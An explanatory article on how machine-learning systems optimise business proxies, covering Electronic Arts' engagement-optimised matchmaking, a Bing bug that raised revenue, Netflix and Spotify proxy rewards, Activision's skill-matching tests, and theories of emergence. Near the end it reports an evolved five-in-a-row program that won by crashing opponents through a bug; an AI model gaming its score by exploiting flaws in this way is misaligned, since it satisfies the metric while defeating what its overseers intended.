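# Unexpected outcomes when machine learning optimises a business objective

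## From a business goal to a number a machine can optimise

In machine learning, a program adjusts itself to fit recorded examples or raise a score, instead of following rules a programmer wrote by hand. Companies use it to choose the next video a viewer sees, the opponent a player meets in an online game, the price of a hotel room and the wording of a chatbot's reply. Each system needs a number to work towards, such as clicks, minutes spent, sales or profit. Sometimes a system raises its number in a way that nobody at the company specified or expected. This can help or harm the company, and in some cases people notice the new behaviour, like it and keep it.

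The business objective is what the company wants, such as players who stay for years or a steady profit. Software can seldom optimise the objective directly, so the company substitutes a proxy, a quantity it can measure and hopes will move with the objective. An optimiser is any process that searches among possible behaviours and keeps the ones that score higher. A training algorithm is an optimiser, and so is a company that tries forty versions of a page and keeps the best.

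### From years of play to the next match

Consider a studio that runs an online game and wants its players to stay for years. Several substitutions separate that wish from what the software does on a given evening:

1. The objective: players stay for years.
2. The metric: the share of new players who come back 30 days after they started.
3. A faster proxy: whether a player starts another match within eight hours.
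4. The training label: a yes or no for each match in the company's records.
5. The policy: the learned rule that pairs waiting players.
6. The action: this player meets that opponent, now.

*EOMM* (Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues, 2017), a paper on matchmaking at the games publisher Electronic Arts, describes steps 3 to 6. Its stated aim was engagement (recorded use of a product, such as minutes, clicks or matches played), not 30-day retention. The first two steps are common practice across the industry.

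Retention is the share of users who come back within a set period, and churn is the share who do not. Game studios usually track retention at day 1, day 7 and day 30. In GameAnalytics' *2026 Mobile & PC Gaming Benchmarks* (2026), which cover 16,262 mobile games, the median game in 2025 kept around 22% of its new players at day 1, just under 4% at day 7 and about 0.7% at day 30. The top 1% of games kept 13–15% at day 30. Analysts compute these figures by cohort, the group of players who started on the same day. *Measuring Player Retention and Monetization using the Mean Cumulative Function* (2017) contrasts cohort retention with daily active users, a cruder count that mixes new and old players. Heavy advertising can raise the daily count while existing players leave.

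The studio measures whether players log in on day 30, rather than in year three, because it cannot wait three years to judge a change it wants to make this month. But a player who logs in on day 30 to collect a free item and never returns counts as much as one who plays for a decade, and the figure does not measure whether either of them enjoyed the game.

Even 30-day retention is too slow and noisy a measure for much of what the software has to learn. Suppose 10,000 people start a game that keeps 0.7% of them to day 30. About 70 come back, and chance typically moves that count by about eight either way. A change that improved retention by a twentieth would add three or four players, too few to distinguish from chance.

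*Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2023) describes the difficulty of assigning credit at Spotify. A single recommendation is a tiny part of a user's 60 days of listening, and if the user is still a subscriber at the end, it is hard to tell which recommendation helped. A month of matches poses the same difficulty. Waiting for the outcome also slows learning. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between waiting for the full reward, which may take several weeks, and using a short-term proxy, which reflects the long-term goal only imperfectly.

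Whether a player starts another match within eight hours is known the same day and follows directly on one match. That removes most of the delay and much of the doubt about which match influenced the player, but the label can be wrong about who has quit. Someone who plays one match every evening for ten years counts as a churner every night, while someone who loses, keeps playing angrily until two in the morning and then deletes the game counts as retained after every match but the last. The choice of window also changes the measured churn rate. When Chen and colleagues counted players who stopped for seven days after a match, the rates in their examples ranged from 2.6% to 5.1%, depending on the player's last three results. With the eight-hour label, nearly half the players in their simulations churned after each match.

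*Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) reports that the more sensitive a proxy is in the short term, the less well it detects movement in the long-term metric. Maystre and colleagues at Spotify measured the effect of this trade-off by comparing two ways of recommending podcasts that a user had never heard. The first maximised the chance that the user would start the show, while the second also estimated how often the user would return to it over the following weeks. The two methods picked different shows for 63% of users. Among those users, the group given the second method's recommendations spent 81% more minutes listening as a result of the recommendation.

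To turn the proxy into something a program could learn from, the team at Electronic Arts took 36.9 million one-against-one matches, played by 1.68 million people in the first half of 2016, and marked each by whether the player came back within eight hours. They then fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical model that turns inputs into a probability. Its inputs were the results and timing of the player's last ten matches, the result of the coming one, and how much the player had played in the past eight hours, day, week and month. The model captures which circumstances go together with stopping, but not whether they cause it. The time of day was not among the inputs, so if tired people lose more often late at night and then go to sleep, the estimated effect of a loss will include some of the effect of bedtime.

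A policy is the learned rule that turns what a system knows about a situation into an action. Here the policy consisted of the churn model and a matching algorithm. For every possible pair of waiting players, the software forecast the result from their skill ratings, looked up each player's predicted chance of stopping after that result, and added the two chances together. The algorithm then chose the set of pairings with the lowest total. Nothing outside that total could affect the pairings, so the fairness of a match counted only so far as it changed the predicted chance that a player would stop.

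### Three places where a metric can steer a system

That design used the eight-hour measure in two ways. In training, it was the label the model learned to predict, and training favoured accuracy, so a model that correctly predicted that every player would leave would have had a perfect score. The pressure to keep people playing came entirely from the matching algorithm, which minimised predicted churn when it matched players.

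A company can also train a model to raise the number directly, by giving it a reward to maximise instead of a label to predict. Netflix does this, as Pan, Tang and colleagues (2024) explained in *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix*. Retention is Netflix's guiding metric, but Pan, Tang and colleagues judged it impractical to optimise alone. Engineers therefore define a proxy reward based on what a member does with a recommended title, such as playing it, finishing it or giving it a thumbs-up, and train a policy to maximise that reward.

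A metric can also influence a system from outside, when the company uses it to choose which version to ship. The company usually does this with an A/B test. It randomly splits live users into two groups, gives one group the current version and the other a changed version, and compares a metric between the groups. Because users are assigned at random, a difference too large for chance to explain almost certainly comes from the change. In *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) call the metric used to make the decision the overall evaluation criterion.

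Social media feeds combine all of this, with different numbers in different places, as Eckles (2021) told a US Senate subcommittee in *Algorithmic transparency and assessing effects of algorithmic ranking*. Models trained on past behaviour predict the probability that a viewer will like an item, comment on it or hide it. The ranking software then computes a score for each item and puts the highest scores first:

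score = w(like) × P(like) + w(comment) × P(comment) + … + w(hide) × P(hide)

The weights w may be positive or negative. For example, hiding an item usually has a negative weight. Companies often choose the weights by A/B test, using user-level metrics such as the fraction of days on which a user logs in. They do not optimise login days directly because that metric is measured per user, not per item, and because 100 items can be ordered in more than 10^156 ways.

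The numbers in these different places can disagree. Pan and colleagues report that models with better scores on historical data often produce flat or negative results when Netflix tests them on members, usually because the proxy reward does not fully match long-term satisfaction. An A/B test can reveal this mismatch when training could not, but only if the test's metric is closer to the objective, and that metric is normally a proxy too. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collected the views of 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities. It found that tests typically last between three days and three months, while the outcomes companies care about appear over quarters or years.

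Testing on this scale is itself a form of optimisation. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and over 100,000 experiments a year, according to Sigerson and colleagues. People are poor at guessing the results. According to Kohavi and colleagues, only a third of ideas at Microsoft improved the metric they were meant to improve. A test shows that a version scored higher, but not how it did so. One of the specialists gave an example of the problem this can cause. A team notices that, in past experiments, engagement at day 7 was correlated with engagement at day 60, so it sends users a notification every seven days. Engagement at day 7 rises, but it no longer predicts engagement at day 60. This is a small case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once it becomes a target.

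### The bug that improved Bing's numbers

Kohavi and colleagues also describe an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, whose top long-term goals included query share (its portion of searches across all search engines) and revenue per search. During the experiment, a bug caused Bing to show users very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user rose by more than 30%.

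Queries rose because people who did not find what they wanted had to search again. People also clicked on the advertisements more, because these had become more relevant compared with the bad results beside them. Kohavi and colleagues liken the gain to that of a shop that raises its prices, which earns more for a while and then loses customers to its competitors.

To find a better metric, the team broke the monthly number of queries into three factors:

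queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The number of users is no help in an A/B test, because the experimenters fix the size of each group. Queries per session is ambiguous, because a rise may mean that people are struggling and a fall that they have given up. The team chose to increase the remaining factor, sessions per user, reasoning that satisfied people come back more often.

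The total number of queries can mislead. In a made-up example, a person makes ten visits a month with two queries each, which is 20 queries. If the results get worse and the person makes nine visits with 2.5 queries each, the total rises to 22.5. Queries are up 12.5% even though visits are down 10%.

The team concluded that a search experiment should not be judged on queries or revenue alone. It recommended raising revenue only where measures such as sessions per user do not suffer, and using the lifetime value of a customer to guide the choice of metric. The claim that the bug would have driven users away from Bing in the long run was still an inference in 2012, though a reasonable one. The same paper describes a bug that gave users a really bad experience and whose effects on their behaviour had not fully faded three months later, but it does not identify this as the same bug. Better evidence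 came the next year from a test, cited by Sigerson and colleagues, in which Bing deliberately made its results worse. Users put more effort into rewording their queries, gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

It is less clear how common such traps are. The specialists whom Sigerson and colleagues consulted, most of them employees of the platforms, thought that short-term effects rarely change sign later. In 200 Netflix tests, the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. The specialists named exceptions, including changes to content quality and aggressive charging in games, and conceded that systematic public evidence is scarce. Their view also concerns only whether an early measurement predicts a later measurement of the same metric. Bing had a different problem, because queries per user could have stayed high for months even if people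 were not finding what they searched for.

A programming mistake, not an optimiser, produced the bad results at Bing. The mistake improved the metrics, so the gap between metric and goal existed before any learning took place. If Microsoft had set an algorithm to try thousands of variations and keep whatever raised revenue per user, it could have found worse search results as a way to do so. A person could also design such behaviour deliberately, and the metric alone would not show which had happened. Any system that raises a business metric therefore leaves open what the optimiser found and whether anyone intended it.

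## Matching players so that they keep playing

In online competitive games, matchmaking software decides who plays whom. Most games pair players of similar skill, on the assumption that people enjoy close matches most. Engagement Optimized Matchmaking (EOMM), which Chen and colleagues developed at Electronic Arts, drops this assumption and pairs people to minimise the predicted number who stop playing. The method is simple enough to work through by hand, so readers can trace exactly how it produces a strategy that nobody wrote down.

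### How the method scores a pairing

Chen and colleagues first took the records of a popular Electronic Arts game, grouped players by the results of their last three matches, and counted how many in each group then stopped playing for seven days.

| Last three results, latest last | Stopped for seven days |
|---|---|
| Loss, loss, win (also draw–loss–win, loss–draw–win and three draws) | 2.6–2.7% |
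| Win, win, win | 3.7% |
| Loss, win, loss (also draw–loss–loss and loss–draw–loss) | 4.6–4.7% |
| Win, win, loss | 4.9% |
| Loss, loss, loss | 5.1% |

The risk of stopping depends more on the next result for players who have lost twice than for those who have won twice. After two losses, the risk is about 2.65% if the player wins the next match and 5.1% if they lose it. After two wins, it is 3.7% if they win again and 4.9% if they lose. Like the churn model, the table shows correlations with stopping, not causes.

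The full method replaces these group averages with the eight-hour churn model's prediction for each player. To forecast results, it uses Glicko ratings, which estimate skill with a margin of uncertainty. Chen and colleagues set the chance of a draw at 20% for every match, because about a fifth of the recorded matches ended level whatever the gap in skill. The software adds the two players' risks for each possible result and weights each sum by the chance of that result:

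cost of A against B = P(A wins) × (A's risk after a win + B's risk after a loss) + P(B wins) × (A's risk after a loss + B's risk after a win) + P(draw) × (A's risk after a draw + B's risk after a draw)

Chen and colleagues find the best set of pairs by treating the waiting players as a graph, a set of points joined by lines. Each player is a point, and the line between two players has a weight that measures how undesirable it is to pair them. A perfect matching is a choice of lines in which every point touches exactly one line, and the software looks for the matching with the smallest total weight, called the minimum-weight perfect matching. Checking every possibility is impractical because 100 players can pair off in more than 10^78 ways, but mathematicians have known an efficient method since 1965. Current versions take a time that grows, at worst, with the cube of the number of players.

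In their churn model, Chen and colleagues assume that an opponent influences a player's decision to stop only through the result, which affects what the software can find. The model does use the goal difference in a player's previous ten matches, but when it evaluates a new pairing, a loss counts the same whoever the opponent is and whatever the margin.

The matching step works the same way whatever quantity it optimises. Chen and colleagues point out that a company could replace churn with time played, or even spending, and leave the rest of the system as it is.

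### Four players in a queue

Suppose four players are waiting to be matched, and no game ends in a draw. A and C are strong, while B and D are weak. A lost their last two games, and the other three each won their last two. A strong player beats a weak one 90% of the time, and two equal players each win half the time.

The fair choice is to match A with C and B with D. A's risk is then equally likely to end at 2.65% or 5.1%, averaging 3.9%. Each of the others is equally likely to end at 3.7% or 4.9%, averaging 4.3%. The other choice is to match A with B and C with D.

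| Pairing | A's risk | B's risk | C's risk | D's risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–C and B–D (fair) | 3.9% | 4.3% | 4.3% | 4.3% | 16.8% |
| A–B and C–D (unequal) | 2.9% | 4.8% | 3.8% | 4.8% | 16.3% |

The algorithm chooses the unequal pairs because they have the lower total risk. (A against D and B against C would do equally well.) A gets an easy match against B, who will probably lose. The whole gain comes from the match between A and B. A's risk falls by about one percentage point and B's rises by about half a point, because a win matters more to someone who has lost twice than to someone who has won twice. The match between C and D contributes nothing because both have won twice. Whoever wins, one ends on three wins and the other on two wins and a loss, and the pair's total is 8.6%. D gets a hard match only because C and D are left over.

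Chen and colleagues expected their method to depart from fair matches, but it has no rule that gives strong players an easy opponent after two defeats. That behaviour results from choosing the matches with the smallest total risk. It also favours stronger players. If B had lost twice instead, the algorithm could have arranged an easy win only if someone weaker than B had been waiting. The weakest players in a queue can provide easy wins but cannot receive them, unless a designer limits the gap in skill or adds computer-controlled opponents.

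The benefit is small. A fall of half a percentage point, spread over four people, means that one fewer person leaves for every 200 such groups.

### When a fair match is best and when it is worst

Chen and colleagues also worked out when equal-skill matching would be the right choice. Suppose that a player's risk depends only on the result of the coming match and not on any earlier ones. Write c for the risk after each result and d for the probability of a draw. The cost of a pair is then:

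cost = d × 2c(draw) + (1 − d) × [c(win) + c(loss)]

The players' skills now affect the formula only through d, if at all. If c(win) + c(loss) is greater than 2c(draw), draws keep more people playing than decisive results do, so the company should produce as many draws as possible. If equal players draw more often, it can do this by pairing equals, which makes equal-skill matching a special case of EOMM. If c(win) + c(loss) is less than 2c(draw), draws drive away more players than decisive results do, and equal-skill matching is, on the same assumption, the worst policy available. If risk depends only on a player's state before the match, the choice of opponent can't change it, and EOMM does no better than pairing people at random.

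The result for equal skill depends on close matches ending in draws more often, and in the game that Chen and colleagues studied they hardly did. The correlation between a draw and the gap in skill was only −0.05, so the simulation used a 20% chance of a draw for every pair. When d is the same for every pair, as in a game without draws, expected churn is also the same, and fair matching is neither best nor worst. Any advantage for EOMM in this game would therefore have to come from differences in players' histories, such as A's two defeats.

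### What the simulation could test

Chen and colleagues tested the method in simulation, not on live players. They simulated rounds of matchmaking with between 100 and 500 people waiting, and gave each simulated person a rating and a recent history taken from the real records. They compared EOMM with equal-skill pairing, random pairing and a deliberately bad matchmaker that maximised predicted churn. After each round, the program drew the results from the skill model and then used the churn model's probabilities to decide who left. The table gives the average number of players who stayed over 10,000 rounds. The last two columns compare the gain over equal-skill matching calculated from these averages with the gain reported in the paper.

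| Players waiting | Equal skill | Random | EOMM | Gain over equal skill, recomputed | Gain over equal skill, as stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.52 | 51.81 | 51.90 | −1.18% | none given |
| 200 | 103.96 | 103.97 | 104.24 | +0.27% | +0.3% |
| 300 | 156.05 | 156.09 | 157.50 | +0.93% | +0.9% |
| 400 | 207.43 | 207.09 | 209.37 | +0.94% | +1.1% |
| 500 | 259.24 | 259.65 | 261.19 | +0.75% | +0.6% |

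The stated gains for 400 and 500 players do not match the averages. They are the gains over random matching, probably copied into the wrong comparison. This error does not change the headline gain of 0.7%, which is the average for the four larger pools. Including the pool of 100 lowers the gain to 0.3%.

The result for 100 players is odd because EOMM chooses the pairs that minimise expected departures, and the simulation then uses the same model to determine who leaves. On average, no other pairing of the same people should lose fewer players. Chen and colleagues suggest that randomness matters more in a small pool. But if the 10,000 rounds were independent, chance would move each average by only about 0.05 players, whereas the gap is 0.62. An error, or a difference in how the program drew the pools, seems more likely.

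In the four larger pools, EOMM kept between 0.8% and 1.9% more players than the deliberately bad matchmaker. This difference gives an idea of how much any matchmaker could achieve. In this model, the choice of opponent has little influence on whether someone plays again within eight hours.

A more serious weakness is that the same churn model chose the pairings and decided who left, so the simulated players behaved exactly as the optimiser expected. The simulation could not have shown easy wins keeping people playing for an evening but boring them within a month, or weak players giving up the game because they noticed how often they met much stronger opponents. It also could not show that eight-hour return was a poor proxy, because it measured nothing else. The churn model fitted the real records well, at least where it predicted a risk below 80%, but those records came from the matchmaker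 already in use. They are therefore weak evidence of how people would react to a system that arranged their wins and losses on purpose.

Chen and colleagues also write that if EOMM keeps 0.7% more players in each round, it will keep 15% more after 20 rounds within eight hours, because 1.007 to the power of 20 is about 1.15. They did not simulate this. The program drew a new pool of players for every round, so an easy win or arranged defeat could not affect a player's next match. Only about 52% of the players went on after each round. If everyone continued at that rate, about two people in a million would still be playing after 20 rounds, and the average number of matches in a sitting would rise from 2.08 to 2.10, or about 0.8%. Some real people do play 20 matches in an evening, but the simulation did not measure the gain among them.

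### Planning over many matches

EOMM considers one match at a time. A better optimiser would also consider how a defeat today affects the matches available tomorrow. In *Matchmaking Strategies for Maximizing Player Engagement in Video Games* (*Management Science*), Mingliu Chen, Adam Elmachtoub and Xiao Lei treat the whole population of players as a system that changes after every round, and look for the matching policy that gives the most play in total.

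The simplest version of the model has strong players and weak players. A strong player always beats a weak one, equally matched players each win half the time, and anyone who loses twice in a row quits for good. Under fair matching, a player who has just won stays for another five rounds on average, and a player who has just lost stays for three more.

The best policy matches weak players who have just won with strong players who have just lost, as often as possible. The strong player wins and is no longer one loss away from quitting. The weak player loses, but one loss is not enough to make them quit. None of these players leaves in that round, whereas under fair matching half of the strong ones would have quit.

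This matching makes weak players quit sooner. Suppose there are enough strong players who have just lost that every weak player who has just won faces one next. The weak player is certain to lose that match, then plays an even match against another weak player who has just lost, and the loser quits. Under these rules, a weak player who has just won stays for three more rounds instead of five. Yet each extra such player now adds nine rounds to the total, six of them played by strong players whom that person's defeats keep in the game. A company that looked only at the total would see it rise and not notice that the weak players who make the increase possible were leaving sooner.

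When weak players greatly outnumber strong ones, the policy also matches strong players who have just lost with weak players who have just lost, so that the weak players are certain to quit. The same number of people leave in that round as under fair matching, but all of them are weak.

The best policy has its largest advantage when half the players are strong and have just lost, and the other half are weak and have just won. Engagement is then a third higher than under fair matching after one round and 50% higher in the long run. The long-run figure is the source of the "up to 50%" gain in the press release *Smarter Matchmaking—Not Just Equal Skill—Could Keep Millions More Gamers Playing, Study Finds* (2026) from INFORMS, the professional society that publishes the journal. The gain shrinks as the strong player's advantage over the weak one shrinks.

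To get a realistic figure, Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei fitted a model with more skill levels and a longer memory of results to 5.4 million matches from Lichess, an online chess site. Their best policy gave 4–6% more engagement than skill-based matching. When they changed the starting mix of players, the gain ranged from 3.2% to 6.9%. Random matching did worse than skill-based matching every time, by between 1.5% and 7.8%. In this model, unfair matches can therefore help a company, but only if an algorithm chooses them carefully. A policy that considered only the next round, with a good rule for breaking ties, came within 0.3 percentage points of the best one, so looking further ahead added little.

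They also proved that total engagement under any policy is finite, however long the game runs. They contrasted this result with the 2017 paper's idea that the advantage would keep compounding from round to round.

As at Electronic Arts, nobody tried the policy on live players. The 4–6% is an estimate of what chess players would have done, assuming their quitting habits stayed the same under a new matchmaker.

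The same model covers two commercial practices that players dislike. One is the use of bots, computer-controlled opponents that can lose without becoming discouraged. Better matching supplies some of the same easy wins, so the company needs fewer bots. On the Lichess data, the published estimate is a 3% cut in the percentage of bots. The 2022 conference abstract estimated a 15% cut.

The other practice is pay-to-win, in which a player buys an advantage over opponents. In the model, some weak players pay after a defeat and play as strong ones from then on. When most players are weak, this can raise engagement because it improves the balance between strong and weak, and according to the conference abstract, even weak players who do not pay are sometimes better off. When strong players are at least as numerous, engagement falls, and the company gains only if the payments are large enough to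 make up for it. When the objective counts payments as well as play, the best policy also gives paying customers priority, although Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei did not write in that preference. Among strong players with the same recent record, the policy gives no easy win to a non-payer until every payer has one.

Some people are more likely to keep playing after a loss, although all of this assumes that losing drives people away. In *Call It a Day*, Avoyan, Khubulashvili and Mekerishvili (2020) examined 35.5 million games by 13,027 players on chess.com. About 60% of the players were noticeably more likely to stop after a loss, and about 25% were more likely to stop after a win. Most kept the same habit from one year to the next. A site could therefore lengthen play by giving weaker opponents to people who stop after a loss, and stronger opponents to people who stop after a win, so that the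 second group loses and tries again. Using their model of players' choices, the researchers calculated that this would raise the number of games by 5.44%. Here too, chess.com did not run the experiment, and the researchers did not account for the possibility that players would notice the change and behave differently.

### Activision's live experiment

In early 2024, Activision, the publisher of the shooting game *Call of Duty*, tested on real players what would happen if its matchmaker gave less weight to skill. Activision's *Matchmaking Series* (2024), a white paper on the role of skill, gives the results.

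*Call of Duty* puts 12 people into a typical match, in two teams. Its matchmaker gives priority to a good network connection and a short wait, and treats skill as one of several further factors. For the test, in *Modern Warfare III*, Activision loosened the limits on skill differences for half the players in North America and left the other half alone. It kept some matching by skill for everyone. (The headline in Video Games Chronicle, *Removing skill-based matchmaking leads to a drop in players, Activision study suggests* (2024), makes the change sound more drastic than it was.) After a month, Activision divided the players into ten equal groups by skill and compared each group with its counterpart under the usual settings:

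- The share of players who returned within 14 days fell significantly in nine of the ten groups. Only the most skilled tenth came back in greater numbers.
- Players were more likely to quit in the middle of a match in about 80% of the population, and only the top tenth showed a meaningful fall.
- One-sided matches became more common at every level of skill.
- The weakest 20–30% of players scored fewer kills per minute, the top tenth scored more, and the rest barely changed.

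Activision tested the change on real players, rather than in a simulation, and counted how many of them came back. It reports similar results from tests over the previous five years. In one test, it protected only the weakest quarter of players and loosened the limits for everyone else. Player numbers, hours played and quit rates all got worse within two weeks.

The results also call for caution, partly because Activision was defending its own matchmaker against players who wanted less matching by skill. The company acknowledges that friends who play together can be in different halves of a test, which mixes the groups. It also concedes that the effect on whether players return "may appear small". Its case for a large effect rests on a prediction that if weak players leave, average players will become the weakest, begin to lose and leave in turn, until only experts are left. That is plausible,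 but a month-long test cannot show it.

Activision did not test EOMM, so its result does not refute the method. Loosening the limits gives people uneven matches regardless of who needs a win, which is closer to random matching than to targeted matching. Random matching also did worse than fair matching in the Lichess calculations. Activision's test is still evidence against the idea that a company can give up fairness without harm. Activision has also found that people report less fun when one-sided matches are more common. The churn model at Electronic Arts could not take this into account, and EOMM treats every defeat as the same when it chooses an opponent.

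Activision also tried the opposite, tightening the limits on skill. Quit rates fell for 90% of players and weaker players scored better, but the most skilled players had a worse time. The company decided against the change, saying it wanted a balance. If it had considered only quit rates, it would have kept the tighter limits, so it evidently weighed something else, perhaps the interests of its best players.

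Some researchers have returned to fairness as the target. Li, Qu and Xu (2026), in *Dynamic Balancing and Matchmaking in Competitive Live-Service Games*, combine matchmaking with adjustments to the strength of the game's characters, and optimise for matches that are fair beforehand and even in their results. On data from the mobile game *Clash Royale*, their policy cut a measure of unfairness and uneven results by more than 35% compared with a baseline inferred from the real game. Fairness is also a proxy, but optimising for it gives the company no incentive to choose who should lose, whereas optimising for players to return within eight hours does.

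### The dispute over *Apex Legends*

Electronic Arts also publishes *Apex Legends*, a shooting game made by its studio Respawn, in which 60 people compete in squads. Many players believe that the game uses EOMM. On the company's forum, ComicBookGuy2727 summarised the 2017 paper for other players and concluded that EOMM affected their matches more than skill-based matching did. The argument relies on people at Electronic Arts having written the paper and supplied the data, which shows that the company was interested in the idea but not that any game uses it.

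Respawn has repeatedly denied using engagement-optimised matchmaking (EOMM) in *Apex Legends*. In *Apex Legends Matchmaking Update* (2023), its matchmaking team said that the algorithm measures skill and arranges the fairest matches it can within a reasonable time. "We never build an algorithm that is directly optimizing for retention," the team wrote. It also denied deliberately giving people easier matches after a run of defeats. The site Twinfinite quotes a Respawn developer who also flatly denied using EOMM. In a later question-and-answer session, which the community manager EA_Mako posted as *Let's talk about Apex Legends Matchmaking*, a studio member said that EOMM would be especially difficult with 60 players, some alone and some in squads, and would defeat the purpose of the ranked mode.

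The technical reason is partly convincing. The matching algorithm in the 2017 paper finds the best set of pairs, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it does not work for larger groups. Activision calculates that 300 waiting players can form more than 8 × 10^20 different groups of 12. But a company could still build a rough version by searching for a good grouping instead of the best one, as Activision does when it matches players on skill and connection.

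Players cannot tell from their own results whether a game uses EOMM. Ordinary skill-based matching also gives players easier opponents after a long losing run, because their ratings have fallen. Streaks can occur by chance too, and Activision points out that about 3% of players would lose five perfectly even matches in a row. EOMM would differ by changing players' opponents after only one or two results, when their ratings had hardly moved. Detecting this would require the match records and ratings of many players.

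On present evidence, EOMM is a published method that its inventors tested only in simulation, and Respawn's denials apply only to *Apex Legends*. Neither the method's publication nor the denials show how other games match players.

Respawn does use retention to choose which matchmakers to release, although none of them optimises retention from one match to the next. The matchmaking team explains that nobody can measure fun, so the studio takes higher long-term retention as a sign that a change has made the game more enjoyable. It tests a new matchmaker on live players for at least a month and is unlikely to release it worldwide unless long-term retention goes up. A version that secretly arranged easy wins could pass the same test as a fairer one. The safeguard is that the engineers propose only changes intended to measure skill better or make matches more even.

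## Designed, foreseen and discovered behaviour

A player who gets an easy match after two defeats cannot tell whether a programmer wrote a rule for it, an algorithm arrived at it while raising a score, or chance produced it. The studio's own staff may not know either. People tend to call such behaviour "unexpected", but the word runs together four questions that can have different answers:

1. Specification: did anyone write the behaviour down, or choose it knowing what it was?
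2. Intention: did anyone want the effect it has?
3. Foresight: did anyone expect it?
4. Foreseeability: could anyone have expected it, with the knowledge and tools of the time?

Designed behaviour is behaviour that a person specified, or chose knowing what it was. A discovered strategy is a way of raising the score that the optimiser found and no person specified, even if someone foresaw or wanted it. The easy win in the four-player matchmaking example is a discovered strategy because no rule required it, although Chen and colleagues wanted its effect and foresaw its general direction.

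A team can fully design a behaviour, such as sending users a notification every seven days, and still fail to foresee that engagement at day 7 will stop predicting engagement at day 60.

A discovered strategy becomes an adopted one when people notice it, understand how it works and keep it. An optimiser still found it, but from then on somebody knows what the system does and intends it to continue.

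### Why people fail to foresee results

The sociologist Robert Merton pointed out in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936) that an unforeseen consequence need not be bad, and he listed five reasons why people fail to foresee the results of their actions. Two are ignorance and error, such as assuming that a method that worked before will work again. A third is the "imperious immediacy of interest", in which someone wants the first result so much that they do not consider what else will follow. A studio that judges its matchmaker by whether players return within eight hours risks making this mistake.

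Merton's other two reasons are values that oblige people to act whatever the consequences, and predictions that change what they predict. The second could affect a matchmaker, because players who learn that the software arranges their wins may value winning less, which would make the churn model's forecasts wrong.

Merton also observed that finding things out takes time and effort, so people often act sensibly on incomplete knowledge. Asking whether somebody could have foreseen a result is therefore seldom useful without also asking how much work it would have taken. A result that an engineer could have worked out in an afternoon was more foreseeable than one that would have taken a two-year trial to discover.

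### What "emergent" adds

Companies and researchers often call unplanned behaviour "emergent". In *Weak Emergence* (1997), the philosopher Mark Bedau gives the word a precise meaning for systems made of many small parts, where a rule governs how the parts change at each step. A large-scale state of such a system is weakly emergent if it follows from the rule and the outside conditions, but can be derived only by simulating the system step by step.

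Bedau's main example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. One starting pattern of five live cells, the R pentomino, throws off debris in all directions. As far as anyone knew when he wrote, the only way to find out whether it would grow for ever was to run it. After 1,103 steps it settles into a stable state that fits in a region of 51 by 109 cells.

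Bedau's definition does not depend on what anyone knows or expects. He argues that even a being with unlimited powers of calculation would have to simulate the system, though it could do so faster. The R pentomino's ending is still weakly emergent even though it is now known. Ronald and Sipper (2001), by contrast, require surprise, along with a design that describes how the parts interact and an observation that describes the behaviour of the whole. They concede that people are easy to surprise, so they ask how quickly the surprise fades once an observer tries to explain the behaviour from the design.

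The easy win in the four-player example hardly counts as emergent by either standard, because a reader can derive it by hand from the table of churn risks and it is no longer surprising after that. With 500 players waiting, nobody could list the pairs without running the algorithm, so the list may well be weakly emergent. But anyone could still predict from the table that the algorithm will tend to give easy opponents to strong players who have lost twice.

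Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, argues that Bedau's condition is too loose and that the large-scale states must also be compressible, meaning that a description shorter than a full record can capture them. This fits the business cases well. "Strong players who have lost twice meet weak opponents" summarises thousands of pairings in one line, which is why it makes sense to call the pattern a strategy rather than just output.

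The word "emergent" is therefore informative when it means that people can learn what a system will do only by running it. If that is true, a careful reading of the specification will not reveal the behaviour, and the company has to test for it. The behaviour may still have been foreseeable. Bedau stresses that weakly emergent results are predictable in principle, because anyone can run the simulation first, and a company can do the same before a release.

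A company's system is hard to simulate because it includes the company's customers. Simulating an open system requires knowing in advance everything that will affect it from outside, and Bedau accepts that nobody can know this in practice. The matchmaking simulation had this limitation, because its players reacted only as the churn model predicted. A trial on live users shows how people really react, but some users will have experienced the behaviour by the time the company discovers it.

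In other uses, the word "emergent" adds nothing. Bedau calls weak emergence "the rule rather than the exception" and allows that even a knife's capacity to slice bread may qualify, so calling a behaviour emergent does not show that it is strange or important. He also admits that people usually cannot prove that there is no shortcut for predicting the behaviour, and have to rely on experience with the system. When a company calls a chatbot's habit emergent because its staff did not expect it, "surprising" is more accurate.

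### Surprises in both directions

The best collection of such surprises comes from digital evolution, a simple form of optimisation in which a program scores a population of candidate solutions, copies the better ones with random changes, and repeats. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) contains 32 first-hand stories from researchers in the field, chosen for their interest from 90 submissions. The collection therefore cannot show how often surprises happen, but it does help distinguish discovered behaviour from designed or foreseen behaviour.

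A bug is a mistake that makes a program behave differently from what its author meant. Bugs can occur without any optimisation, as did the fault that degraded Bing's results, but an optimiser can also discover a strategy that exploits one. In 1997, students at the University of Texas entered programs in a five-in-a-row tournament on an infinitely large board. One entrant, trained by digital evolution, won many games by exploiting a bug in its opponents. It opened with a move an enormous distance away, and the opposing programs ran out of memory and crashed when they tried to expand their picture of the board to include it.

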